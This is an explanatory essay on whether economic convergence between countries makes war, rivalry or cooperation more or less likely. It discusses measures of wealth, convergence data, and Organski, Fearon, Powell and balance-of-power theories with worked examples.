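# Whether wealth convergence between nations makes international cooperation and stability easier or harder

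## What it means for countries to converge in wealth

In economics, convergence means that poorer countries grow faster than richer ones, so the gap in income per head narrows. The countries that are now rich have been converging for a century and a half, but convergence across the whole world began only in about 2000 and has been much weaker. Economists mostly study why convergence starts and stops, while scholars of international relations study how it affects relations between states. Countries of similar wealth might fight less, compete less bitterly and find it easier to act together on problems that none can solve alone. But convergence could also leave the world without a clear leader, which might make conflict and rivalry worse and cooperation harder.

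Scholars have disagreed for decades about whether convergence in wealth makes international cooperation and stability easier or harder. Evidence is thin because great powers seldom overtake one another, but much of the disagreement arises because "wealth" can mean different things. Two similarly wealthy countries may have similar incomes per person, economies of similar total size, or governments that can put similar resources behind a policy or a war. Theories about whether prosperous people still want to conquer their neighbours concern incomes, while theories about who would win such a war concern economies and armies. One scholar can therefore correctly describe two countries as equally wealthy while another correctly describes one as rich and the other as poor.

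### Income, output and usable power

Countries A and B are hypothetical, with proportions roughly like those of the United States and China. Country A has 350 million people and an average income of $90,000. Country B has 1.4 billion people and an average income of $14,000. A country's total output, or the size of its economy, is its population multiplied by its average income, so A's is $31.5 trillion and B's is $19.6 trillion. B's average income is 16 percent of A's, but its total output is 62 percent of A's.

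Now suppose B grows while A does not, which is unrealistic but keeps the arithmetic simple. B has four times as many people as A, so the two economies are the same size once B's income per head reaches 22,500 dollars, a quarter of A's. If B's income per head goes on to match A's, its economy reaches 126 trillion dollars, four times the size of A's. As incomes per head converge, the more populous country's economy therefore first catches up with the other's and then overtakes it.

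Researchers who study war often define parity, or roughly equal power, as the weaker state having at least 80 percent of the stronger state's resources. Measured by total output, A and B enter parity when B's income per head reaches 18,000 dollars and leave it at 28,125 dollars, when A's output has fallen to 80 percent of B's. Throughout this period, B's income per head is only 20 to 31 percent of A's. Similar total output could therefore lead to war between A and B, and similar incomes could still lead to peace, because the two conditions would occur decades apart.

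Population also limits how many countries can rival the leading state. If B had 35 million people, its economy would be only a tenth the size of A's even after full convergence. Dozens of small countries could fully catch up in income per person without shifting any balance of power.

In *The Power of Nations* (2018), Michael Beckley objects to measuring power by gross figures such as population and total output. He proposes measuring a country's net resources, its assets minus its liabilities. He reasons that a poor, populous country uses most of what it makes to feed, house and police its own people, and has little left to use abroad. A full balance sheet for every state is hard to draw up, so Beckley also approximates net resources by multiplying total output by output per head. A reviewer in ISSF's *Roundtable 11-11 on Unrivaled*, a scholars' discussion of his later book, explains that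 the book uses output per head as a proxy for military efficiency. The reviewer also notes Beckley's view that total output overstates China's power and understates America's.

If B has *n* times A's population and *r* times its income per head, then B's total output is *nr* times A's, and its score on Beckley's shortcut measure is *nr*² times A's. When *n* is 4, the two countries have equal total output if *r* is one quarter, but A's score is still four times B's. The scores are equal only when *r* reaches one half.

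| B's income per head (dollars) | Share of A's income per head | B's total output (trillion dollars) | B's total relative to A's | A to B on Beckley's measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14,000 | 16% | 19.6 | 0.62 | 10.3 to 1 |
| 18,000 | 20% | 25.2 | 0.80 | 6.25 to 1 |
| 22,500 | 25% | 31.5 | 1.00 | 4 to 1 |
| 45,000 | 50% | 63.0 | 2.00 | 1 to 1 |
| 90,000 | 100% | 126.0 | 4.00 | 1 to 4 |

The four-to-one figure is only a rough measure of A's lead, because Beckley's index uses multiplication as a substitute for the subtraction he has in mind. If it costs 5,000 dollars a year to keep one person fed, housed and governed, and both economies stand at 31.5 trillion dollars, A has 29.75 trillion left over and B has 24.5 trillion, a lead for A of about 1.2 to 1. If the cost is 10,000 dollars, the lead rises to 1.6 to 1. Both methods put A ahead, but by very different margins, so the index is a better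 guide to which country leads than to how far it leads. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, includes a "Beckley formula" forecast for 2035 in its power index, but gives it a weight of only 0.83 percent (*Economic capability 2035*, 2026).

A haircut or a rented room costs much less in a poor country than in a rich one, so converting incomes at market exchange rates makes poor countries look poorer than they are. *Divergence, Big Time* (Pritchett, 1997) roughly estimates that a country with 70 dollars a head at market rates has about 250 dollars a head after adjusting for purchasing power. If a dollar bought 60 percent more in B than in A, B's economy would already match A's at the starting point of the example. The adjusted figure is a better guide to how people live and to what a government pays its soldiers, while the market figure is a better guide to how much oil or foreign machinery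 the country can buy. Two careful writers can therefore date the same overtaking many years apart, depending on which figure they use.

Japan shows how much the measures can differ. In a 2026 article on interest.co.nz, the economist Keun Lee reports that Japan's total output fell from 74 percent of the American level at the beginning of the 1990s to 13.5 percent in 2026, while its income per head, adjusted for purchasing power, fell only from 86 to 63 percent. Lee appears to use market exchange rates for total output, in which case the weak yen accounts for a good part of the difference.

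### Level, gap and speed

Whichever measure is used, it matters whether a claim is about the level of wealth, the gap between two countries or how fast the gap closes. There is no gap between two countries that each have 3,000 dollars per person, or between two that each have 60,000. But a war between the richer two would destroy more wealth, and their governments could spend more on, say, cutting emissions.

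The income gap between two countries can be measured as a ratio or as a difference in dollars, and the two can move in opposite directions. Suppose A's income per head now grows at 1.5 percent a year and B's at 4 percent, with both populations constant. In the first year, average income rises by 1,350 dollars in A and 560 in B, so the dollar gap widens even though B's income has risen relative to A's. The dollar gap keeps widening for about 36 years, until B's income per head is three eighths of A's. B's total output passes A's much earlier, in about the twentieth year. For about 15 years, B therefore has the larger economy while its people fall further behind those in A in dollar income. It is unclear whether they would call that catching up, and some theories of conflict depend on that kind of grievance.

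The faster one country catches up with another, the less time the two spend near equality. At the growth rates just given, A and B are at parity in total output for about 18 years, or for eight and a half if B grows at 7 percent. A shorter period of parity leaves less time for a quarrel to turn into a war, but also less time to adjust alliances, borders and voting rights to the countries' new relative economic size.

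When a leading country starts growing faster, the income gap between it and a follower can widen even if the follower does no worse than before. Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026), an essay from a philanthropic funder, compares this to cyclists on a hill. Two riders thirty seconds apart get farther apart in metres when the road turns downhill, because the leader reaches the slope first. Similarly, a country ten years behind a leader growing at 2 percent a year has 82 percent of the leader's income. If both eventually grow at 10 percent and the lag is still ten years, it has 39 percent.

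War, rivalry and cooperation also need to be treated as separate outcomes. War is the rarest of the three and the one that researchers count most carefully. Rivalry stops short of war but includes arms races, sanctions, threats and occasional exchanges of fire. Cooperation on shared problems such as disease or climate change can coexist with rivalry. The United States and the Soviet Union were armed rivals for four decades without fighting each other in open war, and during those years they worked together to eradicate smallpox and limit the spread of nuclear weapons. A finding that equal power makes war less likely would therefore be weak evidence about whether equally powerful countries can agree on who pays for a vaccine programme.

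### The record since 1800

For most of the last two centuries, income gaps between countries grew. Figures for the start of the period are guesses, since nobody kept national accounts, and they depend on which places are compared. Ricardo Hausmann's *In Search of Convergence*, in Project Syndicate, estimates that in 1776 the richest country, probably the Netherlands, had about four times the income of the poorest. According to Coefficient Giving, Britain's income per head was about five times Mali's in 1800 and is about 25 times Mali's today. *The Next Great Divergence* (2026), from the United Nations Development Programme, describes "almost no income gap" in 1800, but it compares whole regions, whose averages hide the extremes. In all three accounts, the early gaps were small by later standards.

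In a 1997 paper, Pritchett used simple arithmetic to argue that national incomes had diverged since 1870. Few poor countries have usable figures for that year, so he estimated the lowest possible income at 250 dollars a head in 1985 prices. Below that, he reasoned, people would have been too badly fed for the population to grow. American income per head rose about fourfold between 1870 and 1960, so a country that started at the minimum and kept pace would have reached 1,000 dollars by 1960. Of the 125 countries with data for that year, 42 were below that level and must have grown more slowly than the United States. On Pritchett's estimates, the richest country had 8.7 times the income per head of the poorest in 1870, 38.5 times in 1960 and 45.2 times in 1990. The 1870 ratio depends on the assumed minimum, but the gap widens under any plausible one.

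Among the countries that are now rich, by contrast, incomes converged. Pritchett found that a standard measure of income spread across 17 of them, including Britain, Germany, France, the United States and Japan, fell by about a third between 1870 and 1960 and by more than half between 1960 and 1994. He points out that some of this is an artefact of choosing countries that are rich today, which leaves out the poorer ones that failed to catch up. Still, the group includes most of the great powers that fought the two world wars. Convergence among states with large armies began long before convergence across the world, and it did not prevent them from going to war with each other.

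Poorer countries worldwide began catching up with richer ones late in the twentieth century. In *Converging to Convergence*, Kremer, Willis and You (2021) compared countries' incomes with their growth over the following ten years, for successive decades since 1960. They found that incomes were still diverging at 0.5 percent a year from 1985 to 1995, but converging at 0.7 percent a year from 2005 to 2015. They date the turn in the trend to the late 1980s and actual convergence to about 2000. The pace is slow enough that, on the usual reading of such a rate, a country with one twenty-fifth of a rich country's income would need about a century to reach one fifth.

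*The New Era of Unconditional Convergence* (Patel, Sandefur and Subramanian, 2021) dates the start of convergence a little earlier, to the mid-1990s. Their companion post for the Center for Global Development finds the same pattern in three separate datasets. It also reports that 65 percent of the 43 countries the World Bank classed as low-income in 1990 have since grown faster than the average high-income country. Patel and his colleagues attribute convergence mainly to faster growth in poor countries, whereas Kremer and colleagues find that a slowdown among the richest quarter of countries also contributed. The cause matters politically because a rich country that loses relative position through its own slow growth may react differently from one that is growing well while poorer countries grow faster.

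Not every economist accepts that convergence has happened. In a 2020 paper, Johnson and Papageorgiou measured growth from 1960 and found none. Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of starting date, since with an early start, gains after 2000 have to make up for the losses of earlier decades. Kremer and his co-authors concede that the recent trend could be a blip, but they report that it had lasted 25 years and holds when resource-rich countries are excluded, which would be unlikely if high commodity prices alone had produced it.

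The outlook has since worsened. The World Bank's *Global Economic Prospects* (2026), published in June, describes nearly a lost decade of convergence for developing economies outside China and India. The accompanying statement by the World Bank (2026) projects that by 2028 those economies will have gone almost ten years without narrowing the gap in income per head. An earlier post on the World Bank's blog dates the start of the stall to the early 2010s. Another post reports that the gap between low-income and advanced economies widened by about 10 percent between 2019 and 2025, by the World Bank's measure. BusinessDay reported from the Bank's January forecast that income per head across all developing economies, including China and India, is on course to be only 12 percent of the advanced-economy level.

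"Stalled" describes developing economies as a group. The Bank's comparison divides the group's total output by its total population, so a few large economies can hold the figure down. Fortune (2026) reports from the June forecast that, counted individually, nearly one in two developing economies has failed to close the gap since 2019, which means slightly more than half made some progress.

The exclusion of China and India matters more for questions of war and rivalry. Together they have over a third of the world's people. Each has about four times the population of the United States, so either could match American total output with roughly a quarter of American income per head. Indonesia, the next most populous developing country, would have to catch up almost completely in income to reach 80 percent of the American total. China and India are also still growing faster than the United States.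 For 2026, the World Bank forecasts growth in total output of 6.6 percent in India, 4.2 percent in China and 2.2 percent in the United States. Convergence is therefore continuing in the countries where it could alter the balance of power, although it has stopped in many of those where it would do most to relieve poverty.

Even that depends on the measure. *Global Economic Convergence Is Stalling*, BasisPoint Insight's printing of Lee's article, compares the shares of world output held by the G7 group of rich democracies and by the BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes China and India. The G7's lead shrank from 57 percentage points in 2000 to 25 in 2016, and the catch-up has stalled since. The American share peaked at 31.4 percent in 2001, is just above 26 percent in 2026, and has not been below 25 percent in the past five years. Exchange rates probably explain much of the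 contrast with the Bank's growth figures, which exclude changes in prices and currencies. It is also uncertain whether advanced AI would restart the general catch-up or reverse it.

### What scholars expect to follow

Power transition theorists study how a rising state catches up with and overtakes the leading one. They expect the approach to equality to be dangerous, because the rising state may want different rules and the leader may prefer to fight while it is still ahead. Balance-of-power theorists expect near-equals to deter each other, since neither can count on winning. Others focus on income per head and expect richer countries to have less to gain from conquest and more to lose by attempting it. On cooperation, some scholars hold that public goods, such as safe sea lanes, depend on a hegemon, a state strong enough to set the rules and bear much of the cost. Their critics answer that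 several rich states can share the cost. Sceptics doubt that the distribution of wealth matters much compared with nuclear weapons, territorial disputes and the kinds of government involved.

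## The case that a rival catching up makes war more likely

The political scientist A. F. K. Organski set out power transition theory in his textbook *World Politics* (1958). He argued that war is least likely when one state and its friends are much stronger than any discontented rival, and most likely when such a rival catches up. He also explained why poorer countries catch up economically, so his theory ties economic convergence to war more closely than most theories of conflict do.

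### A hierarchy with latecomers

Organski pictured international politics as a pyramid. *Power Transitions* (Tammen, Kugler and colleagues, 2000) restates his theory, with one dominant state at the top that has more power resources than any other. Below it are the great powers, which could become its rivals but meanwhile share in running the system, and below those are the middle powers, which matter mainly within their own regions. The book counts population, productivity and political capacity as power resources, and defines political capacity as how coherent and stable a country is politically. Population multiplied by productivity gives total output, and political capacity affects how much of that output a government can use.

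The leading state shaped the rules on trade, borders and diplomacy when it was at its strongest, and those rules favor it and its allies. Most great powers accept the rules because they benefit from them, while many weak states dislike them but can't change them. Organski thought the danger came from a state that is both strong and dissatisfied, usually one that became powerful after the leader and its allies had divided up the benefits.

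In his account, such states appear because countries industrialise at different times. He divided development into three stages. In the stage of potential power, most people farm, productivity is low and the government can tax and organise few of its subjects, so even a huge population brings little power. In the stage of transitional growth, people move from farms to factories, output per worker rises, and the state learns to tax, school and conscript its citizens. Its power then grows much faster than that of countries that have not yet started industrialising or have already finished. At power maturity, a country keeps getting richer, but latecomers gain on it because it can move its farmers into factories only once.

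Whether a latecomer becomes a rival depends on its population, since a small country can catch up completely in income per head without becoming one. Organski applied this reasoning to China when it was still very poor. *Power Transition Theory and the Rise of China* (Kim and Gates, 2015) reports that in 1958 he predicted China's rise but was cautious about predicting a great-power war between China and the United States.

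In Organski's theory, parity leads to war only when the rising state is also dissatisfied. A dissatisfied state that is still weak puts up with the rules because it would lose a war over them. Once it is nearly as strong as the leader, it can hope to win. A satisfied state can catch up without a quarrel, as the United States did when it overtook Britain. Organski thought war more likely if the rising state grew quickly, if the leader was slow to adjust its policies and if the two countries had no tradition of friendship.

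The theory depends heavily on the term "dissatisfied", which later scholars have tried to define more precisely. Rauch, who proposes an amendment to the theory, points out that a state can dislike the rules without being willing to commit to changing them. He also objects that the theory treats the rising state's attitude as variable but the leader's as fixed. If a leading state can also be dissatisfied, or can be more or less willing to use its power, its conduct may decide whether a transition is peaceful.

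Robert Gilpin, in *War and Change in World Politics* (1981), reached a similar conclusion by reasoning more like an economist. He argued that a state tries to change the international system when it expects the benefits to exceed the costs. A successful state therefore expands until the costs of expanding further equal the benefits. After that, its position costs more and more to maintain, because arms become more expensive, allies leave it to pay for their defence, its citizens want to consume more, and its technology spreads to other countries. Because countries grow at different rates, the distribution of power changes while borders, rules and prestige stay roughly as the last settlement left them. Gilpin thought this mismatch had usually ended in a hegemonic war, a war over who leads the system. Organski's theory covers only the industrial age, whereas Gilpin meant his to apply to ancient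 Greece as well.

### Who attacks, and when

In 1958 Organski expected the challenger to attack shortly before it caught up with the leader. This timing is puzzling, because a state whose chances improve every year has a good reason to wait. In *The War Ledger* (1980), Organski and Jacek Kugler compared the dates of wars with output figures and found that the wars in their sample tended to come after the challenger had overtaken the leader. They revised the timing but still cast the challenger as the aggressor, because in their view the leading state has little wish to overturn an order that it built.

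The United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and did not attack the Soviet Union, which counts against the argument that a rival catching up makes war more likely. But at least one American president later considered attacking. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) quotes a 1953 letter in which Dwight Eisenhower worried about the cost of staying ready to strike back at the Soviet Union indefinitely. He wrote that this cost could drive the country to war or to some form of dictatorship, and that the government might then have to consider starting a war at the best moment. Eisenhower apparently believed that deterrence would work but doubted that the country could pay for it forever, and a rival that keeps growing makes deterrence more expensive.

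Gilpin gave more weight than Organski to an attack by the leader. A declining state can try to raise more resources, cut its commitments or attack the challenger while it still has the military advantage, and Gilpin thought attacking was the most tempting option. Dale Copeland went further in *The Origins of Major War* (2000), arguing that declining states typically start major wars. He expects a dominant military power to risk war when it believes that its decline will be deep and that only war can stop the decline. Where there are several great powers, he adds, the attacker needs a clear military lead because it may have to fight more than one of them.

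Copeland's argument depends on separating military power from the economic and demographic resources behind it. Germany in 1914 had perhaps the best army in Europe, but Russia had far more people and land and was industrialising quickly. Copeland holds that German leaders chose war because Germany was ahead in military power but Russia had greater potential. Organski sees the same Germany as a rising challenger, since it had overtaken Britain economically and wanted a larger role in the world. Both accounts hold that Germany started the war, but they disagree on whether it was rising or declining.

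Organski's and Copeland's theories also assume different motives. Levy's (2002) survey of the field, *War and Peace*, describes two paths to war in realist thought, which explains world politics by states' pursuit of power and security. On one path, a state wants something that belongs to another and judges that war is the best way to get it. On the other, states that mainly want to be safe arm themselves, frighten one another and end up fighting. Organski's challenger is on the first path. Copeland's declining power is closer to the second, although it fears the future more than its rival's present intentions. Thucydides described a similar fear when he blamed the Peloponnesian War on Sparta's alarm at the growth of Athens, a remark that Graham Allison has since made the basis of a well-known list of cases.

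### The cases behind the theory

Organski and Kugler tested their argument on pairs of leading powers since about 1860, using total output to measure power and the usual 80 percent threshold for parity. They give the results in *The War Ledger* and again in their chapter for the *Handbook of War Studies* (1989).

| Relation between the two powers | Cases | Cases with a major war |
|---|---|---|
| One much stronger than the other | 4 | 0 |
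| Roughly equal, neither overtaking | 6 | 0 |
| Roughly equal, one overtaking the other | 10 | 5 |

No war broke out in the six cases where two states were equal but neither was overtaking the other, so the figures give little support to the simple claim that equals fight. Every war came when one state was overtaking another, but half of the overtakings were peaceful. On this evidence, overtaking is at most a necessary condition for a major war.

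If five wars fell at random among 20 cases, all five would land in the ten overtaking cases only about once in 60 tries. This calculation assumes that the five wars were independent, but a world war sets several pairs of great powers against each other at once, so one government's decision can produce more than one entry in the table. With only two independent wars, the chance that both would fall in the overtaking group is almost one in four.

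Organski and Kugler warn that they have few cases, though they could hardly have found many more because great-power wars are rare. Levy counts about one a decade over the past five centuries, but only three in the twentieth. Organski and Kugler also admit that they did not measure satisfaction, which is half of their theory. Without an independent measure, it is easy to infer whether a state was satisfied from whether it went to war, and then the five peaceful overtakings cannot count against the theory.

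Their table also doesn't show why the two sides fight. A leading country that sees a rival growing could offer it better terms rather than fight a war that would badly damage both. Organski's remark that inflexible leading countries are in more danger suggests that he saw the problem, but neither he nor Gilpin explained why a sensible one would refuse to make concessions.

### War as a failed bargain

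According to Lake and Wan (2025), in *Paradigm Shift*, political scientists used to think of war as a contest in which each side seeks victory. Since the mid-1990s, they have come to see it as a failure of bargaining, because some agreement reached without fighting would have left every side better off. Lake and Wan add that the newer view has replaced the older one in widely used textbooks.

In Powell's version, a dissatisfied state is one that would rather fight than live with the present division. Suppose two states share territory worth 100 and the rising state holds 20 of it. If the rising state would win everything with probability 0.4, and a war would destroy a tenth of the territory's value, fighting is worth 36 to it on average, so it is dissatisfied. But the other state can satisfy it by handing over 16, which leaves the other state with 64, compared with an average of 54 from a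 war. The difference of 10 is the value the war would have destroyed. Conceding remains better than fighting however large the necessary concession is, provided that both sides know the facts and the deal will last.

Fearon's 1995 paper *Rationalist Explanations for War* described two main ways in which such deals fail. The first is that each side knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other does not, and has good reason to bluff. This problem is especially likely with a rising power, because its rivals' view of it may be out of date. In 1904 most Europeans thought that Russia would easily beat Japan, and Russian leaders made no real concessions over Korea and Manchuria. The Japanese, who had better intelligence and knew how far their army had improved, thought they had about a 50 percent chance of winning if they attacked at once. The Russians would not have believed them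 if they had said so, and explaining their plans would have reduced their chances. Fearon suggests that a rising state may even seek out a war to show that it is stronger than others realise.

The second way is a commitment problem, which can cause a war even when neither side is mistaken about anything. Both states may prefer a deal to fighting but be unable to agree, because one of them will later be strong enough to break the deal and no court or police force stands above states to enforce it. Robert Powell analysed this problem in *In the Shadow of Power* (1999) and generalised it in his 2006 article.

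### The commitment problem in numbers

Suppose a rising state and a declining state divide a prize worth 100 in each of two periods. If they fight, the winner takes the whole prize from then on, and the war reduces each side's payoff by 10. The rising state proposes a division in each period, and the declining state can accept it or fight. If the declining state fights now, it wins with probability 0.7, so its expected payoff is 0.7 × 200 − 10 = 130.

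If the two states keep the peace in the first period, the rising state can give the declining one at most the whole 100. In the second period it will offer only what the declining state could then get by fighting. If the declining state's chance of winning has dropped to 0.6 by then, fighting would be worth 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 to it, so peace can give it up to 150 in total. The declining state could get 130 by fighting now, which the rising state can match by offering 80 now and 50 later.

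A steeper decline makes the sum come out differently.

| Declining state's chance of winning in period two | Most it can get now by peace | What it will get later | Total from peace | Value of fighting now | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 100 | 50 | 150 | 130 | Peace |
| 0.4 | 100 | 30 | 130 | 130 | Indifferent |
| 0.3 | 100 | 20 | 120 | 130 | War |

At 0.3, the declining state fights even though the rising state has offered it everything it can. War gives the declining state 130 on average and the rising state 50, so 20 of the original 200 is lost. Both would do better by dividing the prize 70 to 30 in each period, which would give them 140 and 60. The rising state would gladly promise this, but in the second period it will be stronger and will offer 20 instead of 70. Both know this in advance, so the declining state has no reason to believe the promise.

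In Fearon's example, the declining state fights because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, not because it expects the rival to attack later, as in the usual account of preventive war. He illustrates this with the 1991 war over Kuwait. Iraq was never going to invade the United States, but dominating the oil trade would have given Iraq a great deal of leverage over it. Fearon also stresses that war can occur even if neither side is greedy or suspicious of the other's motives.

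Equality has no special role in this calculation. With two equally valuable periods, the declining state fights when the rising state's chance of winning more than doubles between them. A rise from 0.05 to 0.15 therefore leads to war, although the rising state is still far weaker, while a rise from 0.3 to 0.55 does not, although it takes the rising state past equality. The factor of two is specific to this example, but equality has no special role in the general case either. A power transition in Organski's sense is only one of many kinds of shift in power, and two states can stay at parity for decades without either having a reason to strike first.

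The speed of the shift matters because a slower decline gives the rising state more time to compensate the declining state while the rising state is still weak. If the example had a third period, also worth 100, fighting at the start would be worth 200 to the declining state. If its chance of winning drops straight from 0.7 to 0.3 and stays there, peace is worth at most 150 to it, so it fights. If its chance drops to 0.6 in the second period and to 0.3 only in the third, peace can be worth up to 210, so it accepts, even though its chance still ends at 0.3. A drop to 0.5 in the second period would be slightly too fast, since peace would then be worth at most 190.

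Raising the cost of war can also restore peace, but it may take a large increase. At 0.3 in the two-period example, raising each side's cost from 10 to 20 makes no difference. The higher cost makes fighting now worth less to the declining state, but it also weakens that state's threat to fight later, so the rising state lowers its second offer by the same amount. Peace is still worth 10 less to the declining state than fighting now. If the cost is 50, fighting now is worth only 90, and the declining state does better to accept a large share of the prize now, even if it gets nothing afterwards.

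Fearon's own model, which has infinitely many periods, has the same feature. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the rising state's chances of winning now and after the shift, *c* the declining state's cost of war, and δ the weight both sides give to each period relative to the one before it. The declining state attacks when δ*p*₂ − *p*₁ > *c*(1 − δ)². If states care a great deal about the future, δ is close to one and the right-hand side is close to zero, so a moderate increase in the cost of war has little effect on whether the declining state attacks.

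Powell changes two assumptions and gets a more reassuring result. In his version, the declining state makes the offers, so it keeps what the two sides save by not fighting, and war permanently destroys a share of the prize instead of causing a one-time loss. If *d* is the share destroyed and Δ is the one-off rise in the rising state's chance of winning, patient states fight when Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*. They therefore fight once the shift exceeds 11 percentage points if war destroys a tenth of the prize, or 25 points if it destroys a fifth. Every increase in destruction now makes peace easier to keep. In the 0.3 case above, letting the declining state make the offers would alone prevent war, since peace would give that state 140.

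Powell's general condition is that bargaining breaks down when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than the bargaining surplus, which is the total to be divided minus what each side could secure by fighting. He shows that the same condition covers surprise attacks. When striking first brings a large advantage, a state that keeps negotiating gives that advantage to its rival, which amounts to a sudden loss of power.

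All these models assume that a war settles the rivalry for good. Organski and Kugler's own findings cast some doubt on that, since they reported that the losers of major wars had usually returned to their earlier path of growth within about two decades. A declining state that expects its defeated rival to recover so soon would gain much less from attacking than the figure of 130 implies, unless it meant to occupy the loser or break it up.

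### What the argument explains about 1914

The historian A. J. P. Taylor claimed that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Fearon quotes him with approval but makes a more modest claim about the First World War. German leaders in 1914 feared the growth of Russian military power. Russia might never have attacked, but a stronger Russia could have pursued a bolder policy in the Balkans, and Austrian and German leaders thought this might break up the Austro-Hungarian Empire.

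In principle, Russia could have promised to hold back. Fearon thinks nobody would have bothered to propose such a promise because it was so plainly unenforceable. In his view, once Russia was stronger, it would have drifted into a somewhat more assertive policy whether or not it wanted to destroy Austria, and Austria would have had to put up with it. This matches the second period of the example, in which the rising state takes what its new strength allows.

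Fearon does not think that Germany's fear of decline was enough to cause the First World War. German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would accept Austria's demands on Serbia, which is hard to reconcile with a settled plan to fight Russia before it grew stronger. He concludes that the prospect of decline made them much more willing to gamble, and that the gamble led to war because of uncertainty about what Russia and Britain would do. Copeland gives decline a far larger share of the blame. Much of the disagreement is about whether German leaders expected a general war in July 1914 or merely accepted the risk of one, which has to be judged from documents rather than models.

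### Whether states can bargain over power itself

If the problem is that the rising state will be too strong to be held to its word, it could agree to limit its strength. Chadefaux (2011) formalizes this objection in *Bargaining over power*. His two-period model is much like the one above, but the states can divide their military resources as well as the disputed territory. War never occurs in this model, however large or rapid the shift in power would otherwise have been.

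The worked example shows why. In the 0.3 case, the rising state gets 50 from the war. If it gives up enough weapons to keep the declining state's chance at 0.4, the declining state will accept the whole prize now and 30 later. The rising state then gets 70, so it gains 20 by staying weaker than it could have been.

States have often made bargains of this sort. Chadefaux mentions the demilitarised Rhineland of 1919, the removal of Soviet missiles from Cuba and the European Coal and Steel Community, in which former enemies pooled industries they would have needed to arm against each other. Fearon points to an older custom in which a European power that gained territory was expected to let its rivals make compensating gains, which reduced their reasons for attacking it.

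Chadefaux argues that if a shift in power leads to war, something must have made bargaining over power impossible or too expensive. The possible obstacles he names are third parties, domestic politics and the difficulty of exchanging one kind of asset for another. In his model, bargaining can also fail if one state values the future more than the other does.

Domestic politics could prevent a government from agreeing to keep its country weak, since a government that made such an agreement might not stay in office long. Powell describes a related case in which a ruling faction expects victory to strengthen its hold on power. The faction may go to war even though the country would do better to settle, because its opponents at home cannot credibly promise to compensate it for the office it might lose.

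A concession that transfers power can itself create a commitment problem. In 1939 the Soviet Union demanded some small islands in the Gulf of Finland, which Stalin seems to have thought necessary to defend Leningrad. The Finns refused, partly because they expected him to use the islands to press for more, and the Winter War followed. According to Powell, the danger comes from a single concession that changes the balance of power sharply, such as a mountain pass or a line of fortifications, while a series of small ones need not create the problem. In his version of the model, the shift must be as large as one that would lead to an ordinary preventive war.

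Chadefaux's solution is harder to apply to economic convergence than to missiles or islands. His basic model treats the sources of a state's power as separate from the things it enjoys, which he notes may be too restrictive in some settings. The assumption fits missiles, which can be scrapped without making anyone poorer, but not steel mills or a skilled workforce, which raise both living standards and military potential. A poor country that promised to stop growing to reassure a rich one would be giving up much of what it wanted power for. It can still limit its navy or nuclear arsenal, but it will be able to rebuild them as long as its economy keeps growing.

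Economic growth, however, is a slow way to gain power. In *Known Unknowns*, Monteiro and Alexandre Debs accept that large, rapid shifts caused by growth could lead to preventive war but argue that such shifts are rare, according to Monteiro's summary of the article in *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War*, a post on his website. At the growth rates used earlier for countries A and B, A's share of their combined output falls from 62 to 50 percent in about 20 years, or by roughly 0.6 percentage points a year. On the crude assumption that this share is also A's chance of winning a war, a 25-point shift would take about four decades. That is ample time to strike and revise bargains, though a government that looks far enough ahead may still worry about the total shift.

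Debs and Monteiro argue that most large, rapid shifts in power come from military investment, such as a nuclear weapons programme. They expect peace when a rival can see exactly what a state is building, because the state knows that trying to change the balance suddenly would bring an attack, and so does not try. They expect preventive war only when the rival is unsure whether the programme exists.

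On this view, the most dangerous moment in a long economic catch-up can come before or after the two economies are equal in size. A country can spend decades acquiring the money, factories and engineers for a much larger military without building one, and then build it in a few years. The buildup would not stand out in figures for total output, so rivals would have to judge from what they could see of the country's shipyards and laboratories, and they might attack a country that was not arming.

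## The case that near-equal powers keep the peace

A government that cannot tell what a rival will do with its new wealth may still be safer if the two countries are about equally strong. Balance-of-power theorists hold that a state is most dangerous when nobody can stop it, and that equals restrain each other. Hans Morgenthau set out the classic version of this view in *Politics among Nations* (1948). Kenneth Waltz turned it into a theory of the whole international system in *Theory of International Politics* (1979), and John Mearsheimer developed a more pessimistic version in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001). Waltz thought most states would settle for enough power to be safe, whereas Mearsheimer expects great powers to seek as much as they can get, since none can be sure how much is enough.

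### How equality restrains a state

Waltz and Mearsheimer argue that without a world government, each state has to depend on its own strength and its allies. A state can't rely on a neighbour's good intentions, because the neighbour may have a different leader in ten years. Waltz and Mearsheimer therefore explain restraint by what an aggressor can expect to gain and lose.

Suppose the winner of a war takes a province worth 20 from the loser. A state with a 90 percent chance of beating a weak neighbour, in a war that costs it 5, gains 11 on average. Against an equal, it is as likely to lose a province as to gain one, so on average it loses the cost of the war, which will probably be more than 5 because an equal takes longer to beat.

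Organski's answer was that the weak neighbour would give in. Powell (1996), in *Stability and the Distribution of Power*, traces the disagreement to two opposite effects of weakness. A weak state is more likely to accept any particular demand, but its stronger neighbour knows this and demands more. Organski stressed the weak state's readiness to yield, while balance-of-power theorists stress the larger demands. One of them, Arnold Wolfers, thought restraining every nation might serve peace better than the hegemony of even a peace-loving one.

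Because states can form alliances, the argument also applies when individual states are not equally strong. The more evenly states share power, the more coalitions can block a bid for dominance. If four states have 25 units of strength each, four coalitions could outweigh an aggressor: the three possible pairs of other states, and all three together. If the aggressor has 40 units and the others have 20 each, only all three together outweigh it. If it has 55 and the others have 15 each, no coalition does.

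In practice such coalitions form late, because each member would rather let another do the fighting. In the 1930s Britain, France and the Soviet Union each hoped someone else would bear the main burden of stopping Germany.

On this reasoning, catch-up growth helps keep the peace only while it brings states closer to equal power. The balance between the hypothetical countries A and B improves until B's total output matches A's, then worsens as B pulls ahead. A would eventually need allies to restrain B.

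The two camps therefore give governments opposite advice. As *The Balance of Power and War*, a chapter of an online textbook, explains, a balance-of-power theorist would tell a state to keep up with its rivals, while a power transition theorist would tell a leading state to preserve its lead and offer concessions to rising states.

### Two great powers or several

Scholars call a system unipolar if it has one great power, bipolar if it has two, and multipolar if it has three or more. Mearsheimer wrote in 1990 that both bipolar and multipolar systems are more peaceful when the great powers are more equal. Waltz argued that two great powers are safer than several.

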